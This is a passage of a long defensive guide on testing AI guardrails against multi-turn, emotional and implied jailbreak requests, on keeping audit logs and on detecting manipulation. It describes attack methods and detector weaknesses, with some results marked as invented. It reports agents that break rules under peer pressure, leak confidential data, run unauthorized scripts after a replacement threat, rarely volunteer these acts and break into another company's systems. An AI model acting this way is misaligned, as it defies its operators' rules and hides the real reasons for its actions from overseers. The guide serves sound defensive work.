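| Emotionally framed | In the same message, with a sentence about the user's distress | The same sentence accompanies a request for the public code |
| Implied | By making the wish clear without stating it | The user hints at wanting the public code |
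| Spread over turns | In parts, with a last message that refers back to them | The parts add up to a request for the public code |

All the conversations should have the same number of turns, say eight, with ordinary shopping questions filling the remaining turns. In the version spread over several turns, at least one necessary part should come before the last five. Otherwise a filter that receives only the last five turns still receives every necessary part, and the test can't show whether a longer history helps.

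The emotional sentence must not change what the user requests or permits, as it did in Usman's pressure message. To check the hints, people who did not write them should read each conversation and say what the user wants, because the test is meaningless if they cannot agree.

In *CoSafe*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 expand each of 1,400 harmful single prompts into a three-turn dialogue whose last question refers back to the sensitive subject instead of naming it. The dialogues drew harmful replies more often than the single prompts in three of the five models tested and less often in the other two, so testers can't assume that the longer version is always more dangerous. The expansion can also fail to preserve the original request. Yu and colleagues checked 50 dialogues by hand and found three in which the final question had changed in meaning or become less aggressive.

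*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (Qiu and Li, 2026) uses a dataset that has each attack both as one complete prompt and as a series of user messages. The dataset also includes ordinary harmless conversations and "semi-benign" ones, which use harmful vocabulary for a harmless goal. The semi-benign conversations are the more useful comparison, because a filter that reacts to words alone will flag them.

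A harmless twin can also differ from its attack in ways nobody intended. In one group of conversations that Mishra and colleagues generated, the attacks collected details about invented people, while the twins asked about historical figures such as Marie Curie. Their simplest combined score counted recognisable names as a sign of risk, so it rated most of the twins as riskier than the attacks, with an AUROC of 0.16.

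To run the test, the team replays each conversation turn by turn, using saved assistant replies so that the text never varies. It does this three times, giving the filter only the current turn in one run, the last five turns in another and the whole conversation so far in the third. The threshold stays the same throughout, and a conversation counts as flagged if the filter flags any turn. The team should also save the exact text that reaches the filter, since a setting in the connecting software can silently drop earlier turns.

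If one flagged turn is enough to flag a whole conversation, each turn of a harmless conversation is another chance for a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flags 5% of harmless turns, and these errors are independent, it will flag 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%, of harmless eight-turn conversations. The false-positive rate that a vendor measured on single messages can therefore be far lower than the rate for whole conversations.

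Fifty requests in four versions, each with a twin, make 400 conversations and 9,600 checks. The checks would take about four hours at the 1.5 seconds each that OpenAI reports for its default judge. The results might look like this, again with invented numbers. Each cell gives recall on the forbidden requests, then the false-positive rate on their twins.

| Version | Current turn | Last five turns | Whole conversation |
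|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 92%, 4% | 92%, 4% | 84%, 4% |
| Emotionally framed | 90%, 24% | 90%, 22% | 84%, 20% |
| Implied | 36%, 6% | 40%, 6% | 38%, 8% |
| Spread over turns | 10%, 4% | 34%, 6% | 72%, 8% |

This filter catches emotional requests about as often as plain ones, but it also flags up to a quarter of their harmless twins, so it is partly reacting to distress. It misses most hints no matter what text it receives, but for requests spread over several turns, recall rises from 10% to 72% when it receives the whole conversation.

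The fall from 92% to 84% for plain requests might mean that the extra text hides the forbidden part, but it amounts to only four conversations out of 50. Because both runs use the same requests, the team can count those whose results changed. Suppose the filter missed five requests it had caught before and caught one it had missed. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 22% of the time, so the team would need more conversations before drawing a conclusion.

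The plain version is the control. If a filter misses the plain request, its failure on the other three versions is not evidence that it has trouble with emotion, hints or timing.

### How existing guardrails performed on multi-turn attacks

The broadest published comparison is *DeepContext*, from Highflame, a company that sells a rival detector. Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested nine existing detectors and their own, which keeps a running memory of the conversation. They used 210 multi-turn jailbreaks, 35 from each of six public collections, and 800 harmless conversations. The jailbreaks had a median of seven turns and a maximum of 49.

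The table gives most of the results. The false-positive rates are calculated from the published recall and precision. The last column shows recall on JailbreakBench, a separate test in which every request is a single message.

| Detector | Recall, multi-turn | Precision, multi-turn | False-positive rate, multi-turn | Recall, single-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shield | 0.11 | 0.62 | 2% | 0.00 |
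| AWS prompt-attack guardrail | 0.40 | 0.36 | 19% | 0.04 |
| Google Model Armor | 0.54 | 0.63 | 8% | 0.96 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 6% | 0.86 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 0.36 | 0.84 | 2% | 0.95 |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 5% | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 nano as an LLM judge | 0.55 | 0.81 | 3% | 0.91 |
| DeepContext | 0.83 | 0.86 | 4% | 1.00 |

(Qwen3Guard is a family of open content-safety models from the Qwen team.)

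On the face of it, Azure's tool missed almost nine attacks in ten, and no existing detector in the table caught more than six in ten. These results justify testing a filter before relying on it, but they are weaker evidence that the filters fail because the attacks are spread over multiple turns.

In the single-turn column, Azure's Prompt Shields caught nothing and AWS's guardrail caught 4%, although there were no earlier turns to miss. JailbreakBench sets harmful requests against harmless ones on similar subjects, so a filter scores well by recognising dangerous content. Microsoft's list of targets for Prompt Shields includes no dangerous subjects. The score of zero suggests that Microsoft built it for a different target, and the same may be true of the AWS guardrail, which is only one of several filters that AWS offers. Neither result measures how well the vendor's full set of filters would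 work.

Model Armor, Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard each caught at least 86% of the single messages and no more than 54% of the conversations. This seems like better evidence of a multi-turn blind spot, but the two tests contain different requests, so the subject could also explain the gap. Albrethsen and colleagues print one conversation, from a public exercise in breaking a model's rules, in which the user gradually claims an administrator's authority. None of the messages touches on a dangerous subject, so a content-safety model would have little reason to flag the request even if it came in a single message. Llama Prompt Guard 2 caught more of the conversations (60%) than of the single messages (50%). Testing the same requests both as single messages and as conversations would separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the turns.

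Highflame's commercial interest matters most for the row on its own tool, DeepContext. DeepContext was trained on other samples from two of the six attack collections and one of the four harmless ones, which probably made the test easier for it than for its competitors. That advantage does not explain the existing tools' low scores, but the choice of settings could. Albrethsen and colleagues do not say what text they sent to the three cloud services, so the AWS result, for example, could come from checking the whole conversation or only its last message.

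They do report the effect of the input for four language models. The table shows F1.

| Guard model | Last five turns | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (IBM) | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

None of the competitors did better with the whole conversation than with five turns, and Llama Guard 4 did clearly worse. The main comparison uses the better, five-turn scores, so Highflame did not put these competitors at a disadvantage on this point. Albrethsen and colleagues think the harmless early turns dilute the signs of an attack. That would fit the results, but F1 combines recall and precision, so a lower score could also mean that the longer text caused more false alarms.

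### A test in which one of the same guards excelled

Mishra and colleagues got a very different result for Qwen3Guard. Their own detector, CRA-Net, updates its score after each turn. They trained it on artificial eight-turn conversations, then tested it on 750 attacks from the CoSafe collection and 222 ordinary chats that users shared online. Every test conversation had three user messages, so a detector could not distinguish attacks from ordinary chats by counting turns.

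| Detector | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.997 | 0.989 to 1.000 |
| CRA-Net | 0.919 | 0.890 to 0.943 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion parameters | 0.695 | 0.643 to 0.741 |

The existing guard beat the authors' own detector in this comparison, so self-interest is unlikely to explain the guard's score. Mishra and colleagues call the attacks human-authored, but according to Yu and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote the dialogues and people revised only those that its safety rules had blocked. The test shows that CRA-Net can rank attacks from a source it was not trained on, but it is weaker evidence of how any of the three systems would handle a person who adapts to each reply.

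The harmless chats also make the task easier for a content-safety model. The attacks cover 14 harmful subject categories, while the chats are general conversation rather than harmless counterparts matched to the attacks. A model could therefore separate most of them by subject without following how the conversation developed. Llama Guard 3 still scored only 0.695, compared with 0.996 on the artificial conversations, so an excellent result on one set of attacks doesn't necessarily carry over to another.

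### Why one guard model can look poor and excellent

Qwen3Guard caught 36% of the attacks in Highflame's test, but in the other study it ranked almost all of the attacks correctly. The studies differed in the size of the model, the threshold, the text the model received and the attacks, which could explain the different results.

Model size is the least likely explanation for the difference, because the smaller version did better. Mishra and colleagues used the version with 0.6 billion parameters, while Highflame tested the one with 8 billion.

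The threshold could matter a lot, because it affects recall but not AUROC. CRA-Net's AUROC was 0.919, but on the same data, at the threshold Mishra and colleagues had chosen on their artificial conversations, it caught only 20.7% of the CoSafe attacks and flagged 1.8% of the harmless chats. To catch 90% of the attacks, it would have had to flag 16.2% of the harmless chats. A reader who saw only the 20.7% recall would underestimate how well CRA-Net can separate attacks from harmless chats.

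The equivalent figures for Qwen3Guard contradict each other. Mishra and colleagues report that it flagged every harmless chat at 90% recall. If so, the 10% of attacks it missed scored below every harmless chat, and the AUROC could not be higher than 0.90, yet the reported AUROC is. A threshold so low that it flagged everything, including all the attacks, would explain the error. The study therefore gives operators no usable false-positive rate for Qwen3Guard.

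A guard's result can also change with the text it receives, especially if that text leaves out the model's replies. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, gave the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 only the user's messages. Against 2,000 real chats, its AUROC was 0.44 for 537 attacks written by people and 0.19 for 149 successful attacks in which another model escalated gradually. An AUROC below 0.5 means the guard tended to rate ordinary chats as more dangerous than attacks.

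Sheta and colleagues don't treat this as a general weakness of Llama Guard, which its maker designed to classify both prompts and replies. In the successful escalations, the user's messages stayed neutral and formal, and the harmful content usually appeared in the model's reply. Their test deliberately excluded replies because a filter that acts before the model answers cannot use them. An operator who checks only incoming messages has the same limitation, though the model's earlier replies would be available to check.

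Qwen3Guard's F1 in Highflame's test, however, was 0.51 with either five turns or the whole conversation, so the amount of history doesn't explain the difference between the studies. The threshold and the attacks could both contribute, and the attacks probably matter more. A CoSafe dialogue ends with a question on a harmful subject, which content-safety models learn to recognise. Highflame's collection also includes attempts to claim authority or override instructions, and its attacks are longer. This explanation is an inference, because neither study ran the same version of Qwen3Guard on both sets of attacks.

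### Whether to change the filter or its input

A filter that receives only the latest message will miss a request split across messages that are each harmless alone. It may still miss the request when it receives more of the conversation.

Qiu and Li provide the best evidence that a detector's input affects its accuracy, because they varied the input while keeping the detector and threshold fixed. Given each user message alone, the detector classified 77% of conversations correctly and flagged 51% of the harmless ones. Given the accumulated user messages, it classified 89% correctly and flagged 22% of the harmless ones. Recall, calculated from these figures and the mix of conversations in the test, rose only from about 93% to 95%. Nearly all of the improvement came from fewer false alarms, perhaps because earlier messages made it clear that an alarming word had a harmless purpose. Qiu and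 Li had also set up the detector using complete prompts, so an accumulated history resembled its training data more than a single fragment did.

Sheta and colleagues found that whether joining a conversation's messages together helps a detector can depend on the underlying model. Their main detector compares a model's internal response to a text with its typical response to unsafe prompts. On Llama 3.1 8B, checking each user message separately and keeping the highest score gave an AUROC of 0.81, against 0.74 for all the messages joined together. On Qwen2.5 7B, the joined messages did slightly better, at 0.59 against 0.56, though neither score is good enough to use.

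An LLM judge can miss attacks because of its instructions, even when it receives every turn. Highflame told GPT-5 nano to look for overridden instructions, adopted personas, disguised text and direct requests for harmful material, all of which can appear in a single message. Highflame didn't tell it to check whether the conversation was escalating or whether separate answers added up to something forbidden, so the lower F1 with the full history is partly a result of the instructions.

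Judges can do better on whole conversations. On Mishra and colleagues' artificial test, GPT-4o mini perfectly separated attacks from matched harmless conversations, which is encouraging, although the test was probably too easy. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, tested detectors on a larger set of 14,038 conversations. Claude Opus 4.7 was the strongest existing model they tested, with an F1 of about 0.87, while their own conversation-level detector reached 0.94. They work for Zscaler, another security vendor, so their detector's lead needs independent confirmation. Claude's result is more useful here because it suggests that a general model can detect many multi-turn attacks without special training.

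These misses therefore come mainly from what the filters test for. Prompt Shields and Prompt Guard look for explicit attacks on instructions, and lengthening a transcript of polite requests doesn't add any. Conversation history can help content-safety models identify a harmful subject that the last message only refers to, but it can also make that subject harder to detect by surrounding it with harmless text. Changing the input is still worth trying before buying another product, because it costs little and the matched test will show whether it worked.

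Based on the invented results, the shop would do best to run its filter twice, on the current turn to detect plain requests and on the whole conversation to detect requests spread over turns. If either check could raise an alert, the filter would wrongly flag between 8% and 12% of the harmless twins of the spread requests, depending on how often both checks flag the same conversation. Neither check would help detect hints, so the shop would need a different detector for those.

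## Keeping records from which a conversation can be judged

A team has the full text of any test conversations it writes, but for real customer conversations it has only what the system stored, which is often one line of metadata per model call. The team can later look for pressure that no filter flagged only if the system kept enough of the conversation.

### Two records of the same conversation

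Suppose a customer wants a refund for a coat long after the return period has ended. He wears down the shop's agent over four turns on Monday and collects the money on Tuesday, in a new conversation. A typical security record might contain these rows, all with the same account number and model name.

| Time | Tokens in | Tokens out | Tool call | Filter verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 14:02 | 610 | 85 | Order lookup | Pass |
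| Monday 14:04 | 760 | 90 | None | Pass |
| Monday 14:07 | 930 | 110 | None | Pass |
| Monday 14:11 | 1,140 | 95 | None | Pass |
| Tuesday 09:15 | 640 | 70 | Refund | Pass |

Nothing here looks wrong. The incoming tokens rise during Monday, as they do in any conversation where the application resends the earlier turns with each new message. A fuller record of the same five turns might look like the one below. The messages are shortened to descriptions, and the filter flags scores of 0.5 or more.

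| Turn | Customer | Agent | Filter score | Memory and other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Monday | Asks for the refund | Refuses because the return period is over | 0.04 | None |
| 2, Monday | Asks again and describes a hard month | Refuses and apologises | 0.09 | None |
| 3, Monday | Asks again and blames the agent | Refuses but offers to look for an exception | 0.16 | None |
| 4, Monday | Asks again and says time is short | Agrees that an exception would be fair | 0.21 | A returns agent writes that it has made exceptions before; the shop's agent saves a note that this customer is owed one |
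| 5, Tuesday | Asks for the agreed refund | Issues it | 0.03 | The agent reads Monday's note |

The record needs both sides of every turn, because the customer's messages show only that he kept asking, while the agent's replies show it moving from refusal to agreement. The record should also mark refusals in their own field and keep blocked messages, which the chat history may omit, under a separate label.

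The raw scores rise fivefold on Monday, but the verdicts don't change. To compare scores over time, the team also needs to know which version of the filter produced them. The harmful action comes on Tuesday, in the turn with the lowest score, and anyone who read only that conversation would see a customer collecting what the shop had promised. The saved note links the two days, so the record should show which conversation wrote it and which later ones read it. Matching account numbers would also link them, unless the customer had switched accounts.

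A record that starts halfway through a conversation can be unhelpful. Mishra and colleagues' detector compares each turn with the user's initial purpose, adds up the sensitive details revealed so far and tracks changes in the refusal rate. A log of only the last five turns could leave out the initial purpose, and a log of only the user's messages would leave out the refusals.

Some evidence suggests that logs should include agents' memories and messages from other agents. The South Korean newspaper 서울신문 (Seoul Shinmun), in *승인은 나중에 받자” 부추기자…AI 에이전트, 기밀정보 무단 공개* (2026), reports an experiment by researchers at New York University Abu Dhabi, McGill University and elsewhere. They gave agents 210 tasks in each of 16 simulated workplaces, 3,360 in all, and compared six LLMs. Some workplaces included another agent's advice to skip a safety step, stored memories of past exceptions, or a superior's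 order to act first and get approval later. Agents disclosed confidential information without authorisation in 16.5% of cases when none of these was present, 60.1% when two were combined and 50.3% when all three were, so the effects do not simply add up. An investigator who had only the user's messages would not see the factors that the experiment varied.

### What logging standards keep by default

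OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for recording what software does. Its basic unit, the span, records one operation, such as a call to a model. A trace joins the spans that belong to one request. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists the fields for a model call and specifies which ones software should fill in by default. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* does the same for agents.

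| What later analysis needs | How the conventions treat it |
|---|---|
| Model name, token counts, why the reply ended | Recorded by default where available |
| Name and identifier of the agent | Recorded where they exist |
| Conversation identifier | Recorded if the software has one available |
| Messages, replies and system prompt | Off unless the operator opts in |
| Tool calls | Tool name by default; arguments and results only if the operator opts in |
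| Memory writes | No operation of their own |
| Link to an earlier conversation | No field among those for a model call |

With these defaults, the shop would have something close to the first of its two records. The reason a reply ended does not show whether it was a refusal, because a polite refusal normally ends in the same way as any other reply. If the agent saves notes through a tool, the log will contain the tool's name but not the note. OpenTelemetry also has fields for an evaluator's name, score and label. An operator could store raw filter scores there, but would need software to write them.

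OpenTelemetry's *Moved* announces that the project now maintains the conventions in a separate repository. The software company TrueFoundry reports that operators still choose whether to record message content.

A framework that manages the chat history should supply the conversation identifier, but developers who manage the history in their own code have to add it themselves. Without it, a ten-turn conversation becomes ten unrelated traces, according to Last9, which offers an extension for this purpose. If an operator also saves money by keeping only a random tenth of traces, and each turn has its own trace, about one in 100,000 five-turn conversations will be kept whole.

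OpenTelemetry has good reasons for leaving out message text. Messages are large and sensitive, regulations may restrict their storage, and the engineers who maintain a system don't necessarily need to read what its users write. For live systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately, with its own access controls, and putting only a reference in the span. Software can save the text there even when sampling drops the span. The conventions don't yet define a common format for these references, so each operator has to design the link and check that it works.

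### Why an agent's stated reasons are not enough

An experiment by the security company Check Point suggests that agents' explanations of their actions can omit an important influence, so an operator who relies on those explanations in order to keep less text may miss it. @IT's *「AIは仲間がルールを破ると自分も破る」 違反率98％の実験結果が人間過ぎた* dates the experiment to October 12, 2026.

In *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, Check Point's AI research engineer, Viljami Laurmaa, describes an agent that ran on an unnamed leading model and worked in a simulated finance team. Its instructions prohibited access to a folder, but the report it had to write required a file from that folder. To obey the rule, it had to say that it was blocked and ask for help. Before each step, it read a shared board with updates from ten teammates. Check Point scripted all the updates, so it could repeat each condition hundreds of times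 and change one thing at a time. It also adjusted the scenario so that the agent would break the rule roughly half the time.

In some conditions, teammates argued for opening the folder. In others, they promised to obey the rule and later reported that they had reconsidered and opened the file. These teammates gave no reasons and did not ask the agent to follow them. The table shows how often the agent opened the folder in each condition and in the unchanged scenario from the same series of runs.

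| What the teammates did | Folder opened | Unchanged scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Insisted that the restriction had been lifted | 11% | 33% |
| Argued that the benefit outweighed the cost | 9% | 33% |
| Asked for a favour in return for earlier help | 17% | 33% |
| One teammate reversed its position | 48% | 33% |
| Four teammates reversed | 74% | 44% |
| Eight teammates reversed | 98% | 44% |

Direct arguments made violations less common, much as most of the faulty arguments in the sycophancy study were less effective than plain repetition. Laurmaa suggests that the agent could recognise open advocacy as pressure, whereas a reversal seemed to carry new information. That fits the results, but the agent also learns from a report of opening the folder that access works and has no obvious consequence. The teammates who insisted made a similar claim, that several of them had already read the file,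 and the violation rate fell. Because they combined this claim with insistence, the comparison does not show which part of a reversal matters.

With hundreds of runs, the rise from 44% to 98% is too large to be chance. But it was measured on one model in one scenario, as @IT cautions, and Check Point deliberately chose a scenario in which the agent might either follow or break the rule. The messages might have little effect on a model that almost never breaks it. Check Point also sells a product that blocks unauthorised agent actions, and Laurmaa's article ends by recommending it. Other researchers cannot repeat the test exactly because the model is unnamed. In a follow-up, messages from agents that had broken the rule were as influential as the scripted ones, so the effect does not seem to depend on Check Point's wording.

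The agent broke the rule more than 400 times after at least one teammate had reversed, and it never gave a teammate as a reason. In about 90% of these cases it gave no explanation. In the others it cited an unverified message saying that the restriction had been lifted. Laurmaa states that the runs were otherwise identical, which implies that the message was on the board in every run. If so, it can't account for the rise.

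The agent opened the folder in 44% of runs without any reversals, so even with eight reversals, a little under half of the violations would probably have happened anyway. In those runs, the agent may have been accurate in not mentioning its teammates, so it did not necessarily conceal their influence all 400 times. The comparison shows that reversals caused many of the other violations, but nobody can tell from one run, or from the agent's account of it, whether reversals caused that violation.

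Questioning the agent afterwards can help establish what it did. In AE Studio's test, according to TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts*, agents volunteered only 15 of 117 script executions but admitted 109 when asked directly. Investigators can easily check an agent's admission against the tool log, but not its explanation of why it acted. Laurmaa does not report asking the agent whether its teammates had influenced it.

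Stated reasons can still be useful leads. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and one of them wrote in a message, "task impossible, peers doing it." Investigators would want to keep that message, but it does not prove that the agent would have stopped if its peers had. Researchers at Anthropic treat a model's written reasoning with caution because it may not reflect how the model reached its decision. They also look at similar runs and at how changes to the set-up affect behaviour.

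The shop could do the same with a complete record. It could replay Monday's conversation many times, with and without the returns agent's message, and count how often its agent agrees to an exception. The record would need to include the system prompt, the model version, the contents of memory and every message in the order the agent received it. Laurmaa recommends keeping the messages and their order for each agent in a team. If several agents drop the same restriction within a short time, investigators also need synchronized clocks to tell which agent changed first.

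### What storing emotional conversations costs

A record complete enough to replay a conversation also contains whatever the customer confided. A man who mentions his father's death to explain a late return probably doesn't expect the shop's security staff to read about it. The team can't keep only suspicious conversations, because it needs harmless emotional ones to measure how often its detector flags people in distress. Storing the records separately limits who can read them, but a breach or misuse of that store would expose them all.

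With short retention, the team keeps the full text for a fixed period, such as seven days, and then deletes it. The team can investigate recent incidents in detail and replay them, but it loses the evidence for cases that develop slowly. If the customer with the coat had waited ten days to collect his refund, the conversation that produced the note would be gone. The team also couldn't run an improved detector on last quarter's conversations to find out what the old one missed.

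Automated summaries can be kept for longer. An LLM might reduce Monday's conversation to a sentence saying that the customer requested a late refund and the agent agreed to an exception. This is accurate, but it omits that the customer asked four times and the agent refused three times. The shop could instruct the LLM to count requests and refusals if it knew beforehand that they would matter. A summary can also retain private details while omitting the pressure on the agent, and text written to manipulate the agent might also affect the LLM that summarises it.

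Stored scores take up little space and reveal the least about the customer. But a reviewer who sees only a score of 0.74 cannot tell whether the customer was threatening the agent or grieving, so neither the reviewer nor the customer can challenge a false alarm. The scores also preserve whatever the filter missed, so if it gave every hint a low score, nobody can use those scores to find the hints later.

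### Whether a numerical state can serve as an audit trail

DeepContext, a detector by Albrethsen and colleagues, updates a list of 2,048 numbers after each turn. As a compromise, they propose that companies monitor how this list changes instead of storing and reviewing large amounts of text. They call it a "compact, mathematical audit trail" of the user's intent.

Storing the states probably would not save space. At two bytes per number, the precision used in training, each state takes 4,096 bytes, while a 100-word English message takes about 600. Keeping only the final state would save space in a long conversation, but the company could not follow the changes that the proposal depends on.

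The contents are a bigger problem. As Albrethsen and colleagues describe it, the detector encodes the user's message at each turn. The shop's stored states would therefore omit the agent's refusals, its eventual agreement, the saved note and the refund. A reviewer could not interpret any of the 2,048 numbers in a state. Each update also blends the new message with earlier ones, so a reviewer could not tell from the state which turn raised the risk or why. After the vendor retrains the detector, old states may not be comparable with new ones, and the company would need the text of old conversations to produce new states for them.

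Albrethsen and colleagues did not report testing whether investigators could reconstruct an incident from DeepContext's states, and they list precise audit trails as a possible benefit of future work that would add fixed rules. A fair test would give reviewers only the states and scores from labeled conversations and ask them what the user wanted, whether the rules allowed it and whether the model's behaviour changed. The published design would give reviewers little basis for answering any of these questions. Investigators would also need to test whether someone could recover private details from the numbers before treating them as safe to keep.

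A company could still use the states as an index. If it found one manipulated conversation, it could search for others with a similar sequence of states, then read any of their text it had kept. This makes it more important to choose the right text to keep.

Keeping flagged conversations longer and deleting the rest quickly removes the evidence of what the detector missed. In the earlier invented example, ten of the 865 unflagged conversations were harmful. If the shop also kept a random tenth of the unflagged conversations, about 87, the sample would contain one of the ten on average. That is too few to measure recall precisely from one batch, but samples from many batches would give the shop an estimate. The shop would, however, be keeping some private conversations in which nothing was wrong.

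## Detecting emotional tone and implied meaning

Emotion alone cannot distinguish a grieving man who is owed a refund from a customer who pleads for one that the rules forbid. An emotion label describes what the writer expresses, whereas manipulation is a way of influencing someone. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines manipulation as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. By that definition, how calm or desperate a message sounds does not determine whether it is manipulative. The definition concerns people, so for an AI assistant the practical test is still whether the rules allow the request.

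### Four methods applied to the same two messages

Suppose two customers write to the shop's assistant, and both messages open with the same sentences about the writer's despair after his father's death. The first customer then asks how to return a gift he bought last week, which the shop allows. The second asks for a refund on a coat long after the return period ended and implies, in neutral words, that the assistant will be to blame for his suffering if it refuses. The table shows invented scores that four kinds of detector might give these messages.

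| Method | Gift, return allowed | Coat, refund forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Word list, from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive) | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Emotion classifier | Sadness, 0.93 | Sadness, 0.91 |
| Technique classifier | Guilt appeal, 0.22 | Guilt appeal, 0.71 |
| LLM judge with a cue list and the return policy | Distress, permitted request | Distress and blame, forbidden request |

A word list gives each emotional word a fixed score, and the program adds up or averages the scores in a message. The blame in the second message uses no listed words, so the two messages get the same score. Without a rule for negation, the program also counts "happy" as positive in "not happy".

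An emotion classifier learns from sentences people have labeled by emotion. It can detect grief in a message that only mentions how quiet the house is now, which a word list would miss. More accuracy doesn't help with this pair, because both customers express sadness and the classifier already labels both correctly.

A technique classifier learns labels for tactics such as guilt appeals, false urgency or claimed authority, so it can detect the blame. Its accuracy depends on its training examples. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier collections of manipulative dialogue, whose sources include films, courtroom transcripts, reality television and conversations written by LLMs. Screenwriters usually want the audience to notice the manipulation, so a classifier trained on films may do worse on customers who want to hide it. The classifier also doesn't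 take the shop's refund policy into account, so it will probably also flag a customer who blames the assistant while asking for a refund he is owed.

An LLM judge can take as input the policy, the earlier turns and a list of cues with definitions and examples, then assess separately whether the user is applying pressure and whether the rules allow the request. It is therefore the only one of the four methods that could distinguish these customers for the right reason. It is also the slowest, its results can change with the wording of its instructions, and it may be manipulated by the text it reads.

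To save money, a team might run the emotion classifier first and send only emotional conversations to the judge. The judge would then never receive the conversation in which the customer politely asks for the same fee waiver six times.

### Why a hint needs its context

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of how people convey more than they state. He argued that listeners assume a speaker is cooperating, which means saying enough, saying what they believe to be true, keeping to the point and being clear. When a remark seems to fall short, the listener looks for a further meaning that would make it cooperative. Grice called this meaning an implicature.

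A customer might mention that a friend got free delivery last week. If the assistant has just quoted him a delivery fee, the remark is relevant only if he wants the same treatment, so it works as a request. If the assistant has just asked how he heard about the shop, the remark answers the question. A filter that receives only the remark can't distinguish the two cases. The customer can also cancel the implied request in his next message by explaining that he only wondered whether his friend's invoice was wrong. A detector therefore needs the turns before a hint and sometimes the turn after it.

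Language models vary in how well they detect implied meaning. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) reports that some of the best models approach human performance on selected tests of implicature, while smaller or open models often interpret remarks literally or rely on shallow cues. This matters for guardrails, because operators often choose small models for speed. The main assistant might therefore detect a hint that the filter in front of it misses.

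Tests of this kind are also easier than monitoring in one respect, because they typically supply the relevant context and a question about what the speaker meant, whereas a guardrail must first detect that a remark has a second meaning.

An operator could ask an LLM judge to write out the implied request in plain words, then check the result against the policy. For the delivery hint, the judge would write that the customer wants the fee waived, which an ordinary rule could then check. However, a judge that must produce one restatement may invent a meaning, such as a threat in the angry customer's remark that the shop will be hearing from him. Asking for both a harmless and a harmful reading reduces that risk.

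### Weighing two readings of a conversation

*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) builds a defence around this comparison by training the main model itself rather than adding a separate guardrail. Before each reply, the model writes a short structured analysis of the conversation so far, which the user isn't meant to see.

It first lists any manipulation cues that it finds, from a set of 11.

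| Kind of cue | Cues |
|---|---|
| Personal influence | Emotional pressure, building rapport, claiming authority, claiming an academic purpose |
| Structure of the conversation | Gradual escalation, splitting a task into harmless parts, approaching the target through a related harmless subject |
| Reframing and evasion | Fiction or role-play, treating the request as routine, using earlier replies to keep pushing, hiding the intent in code or concealed instructions |

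Only one of the 11 is emotional, and its definition covers any use of distress or urgency, so both of the shop's grieving customers could trigger it.

The model then makes the strongest case that the user's purpose is legitimate and the strongest case that it is manipulative, and rates how plausible each is from 1 to 10. Miah and colleagues added this step because a model that settles on one interpretation early tends to use the rest of its reasoning to justify it. The model uses the cues and the two cases to give the conversation an overall risk score from 1 to 5. Scores of 1 and 2 lead to a normal answer, 3 to a limited one, and 4 and 5 to a refusal. A sensitive but harmless request scores 2, so a difficult subject alone should not lead to a refusal.

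To train Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers collected 4,000 conversations from five automated attack frameworks, 2,400 ordinary conversations and 600 on sensitive but harmless subjects. In the last group, an LLM wrote up to three earlier turns that gradually led to a harmless final question. This should teach the model that a conversation can escalate without being an attack. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the example analyses for every turn.

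After learning to imitate these analyses, the model was trained further using rewards. The cue reward starts with the number of cues the model identified correctly, subtracts half a point for each one it missed or invented, and divides the result by the number Claude found. If Claude found three cues and the model named two of them plus a wrong one, the reward would be (2 − 0.5 × 2) ÷ 3, or 0.33. Underestimating the risk score by one point is penalised twice as heavily as overestimating it by one. The largest share of the reward depends on whether the final reply suits the correct action. Because the cue reward measures agreement with Claude, any bias in how Claude identifies emotional pressure could carry over to the new model.

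The researchers then tested 120 harmful goals kept out of training. The table shows the percentage of goals for which each attack succeeded. STAIR, an earlier defence that also reasons before answering, had the lowest average attack success rate of the six alternatives tested.

| Attack framework | No defence | STAIR | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | 90.8 | 44.2 | 20.8 |
| Crescendo | 74.2 | 10.0 | 14.2 |
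| ActorAttack | 45.0 | 10.0 | 4.2 |
| Chain-of-Attacks | 98.3 | 42.5 | 21.7 |
| ICON | 86.7 | 69.2 | 1.7 |
| FITD | 80.8 | 24.2 | 20.0 |
| AMA | 48.3 | 20.0 | 19.2 |
| Average | 74.9 | 31.4 | 14.5 |

TRACE reduced every attack's success rate substantially, but its training data included conversations from the first five frameworks. It did not include FITD or AMA, where TRACE's lead over STAIR was only five goals out of 120 and one goal, respectively. The average therefore probably exaggerates TRACE's advantage against an unfamiliar attack.

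TRACE's clearer advantage over STAIR is that it rejects far fewer harmless requests. On two sets of prompts that sound dangerous but aren't, TRACE answered an average of 93.3% in full, compared with 93.0% for the undefended model and 53.1% for STAIR. The remaining 6.7% can include partial answers as well as refusals. The 2,327 prompts are single requests, so the result doesn't show how TRACE would treat a distressed customer over several turns.

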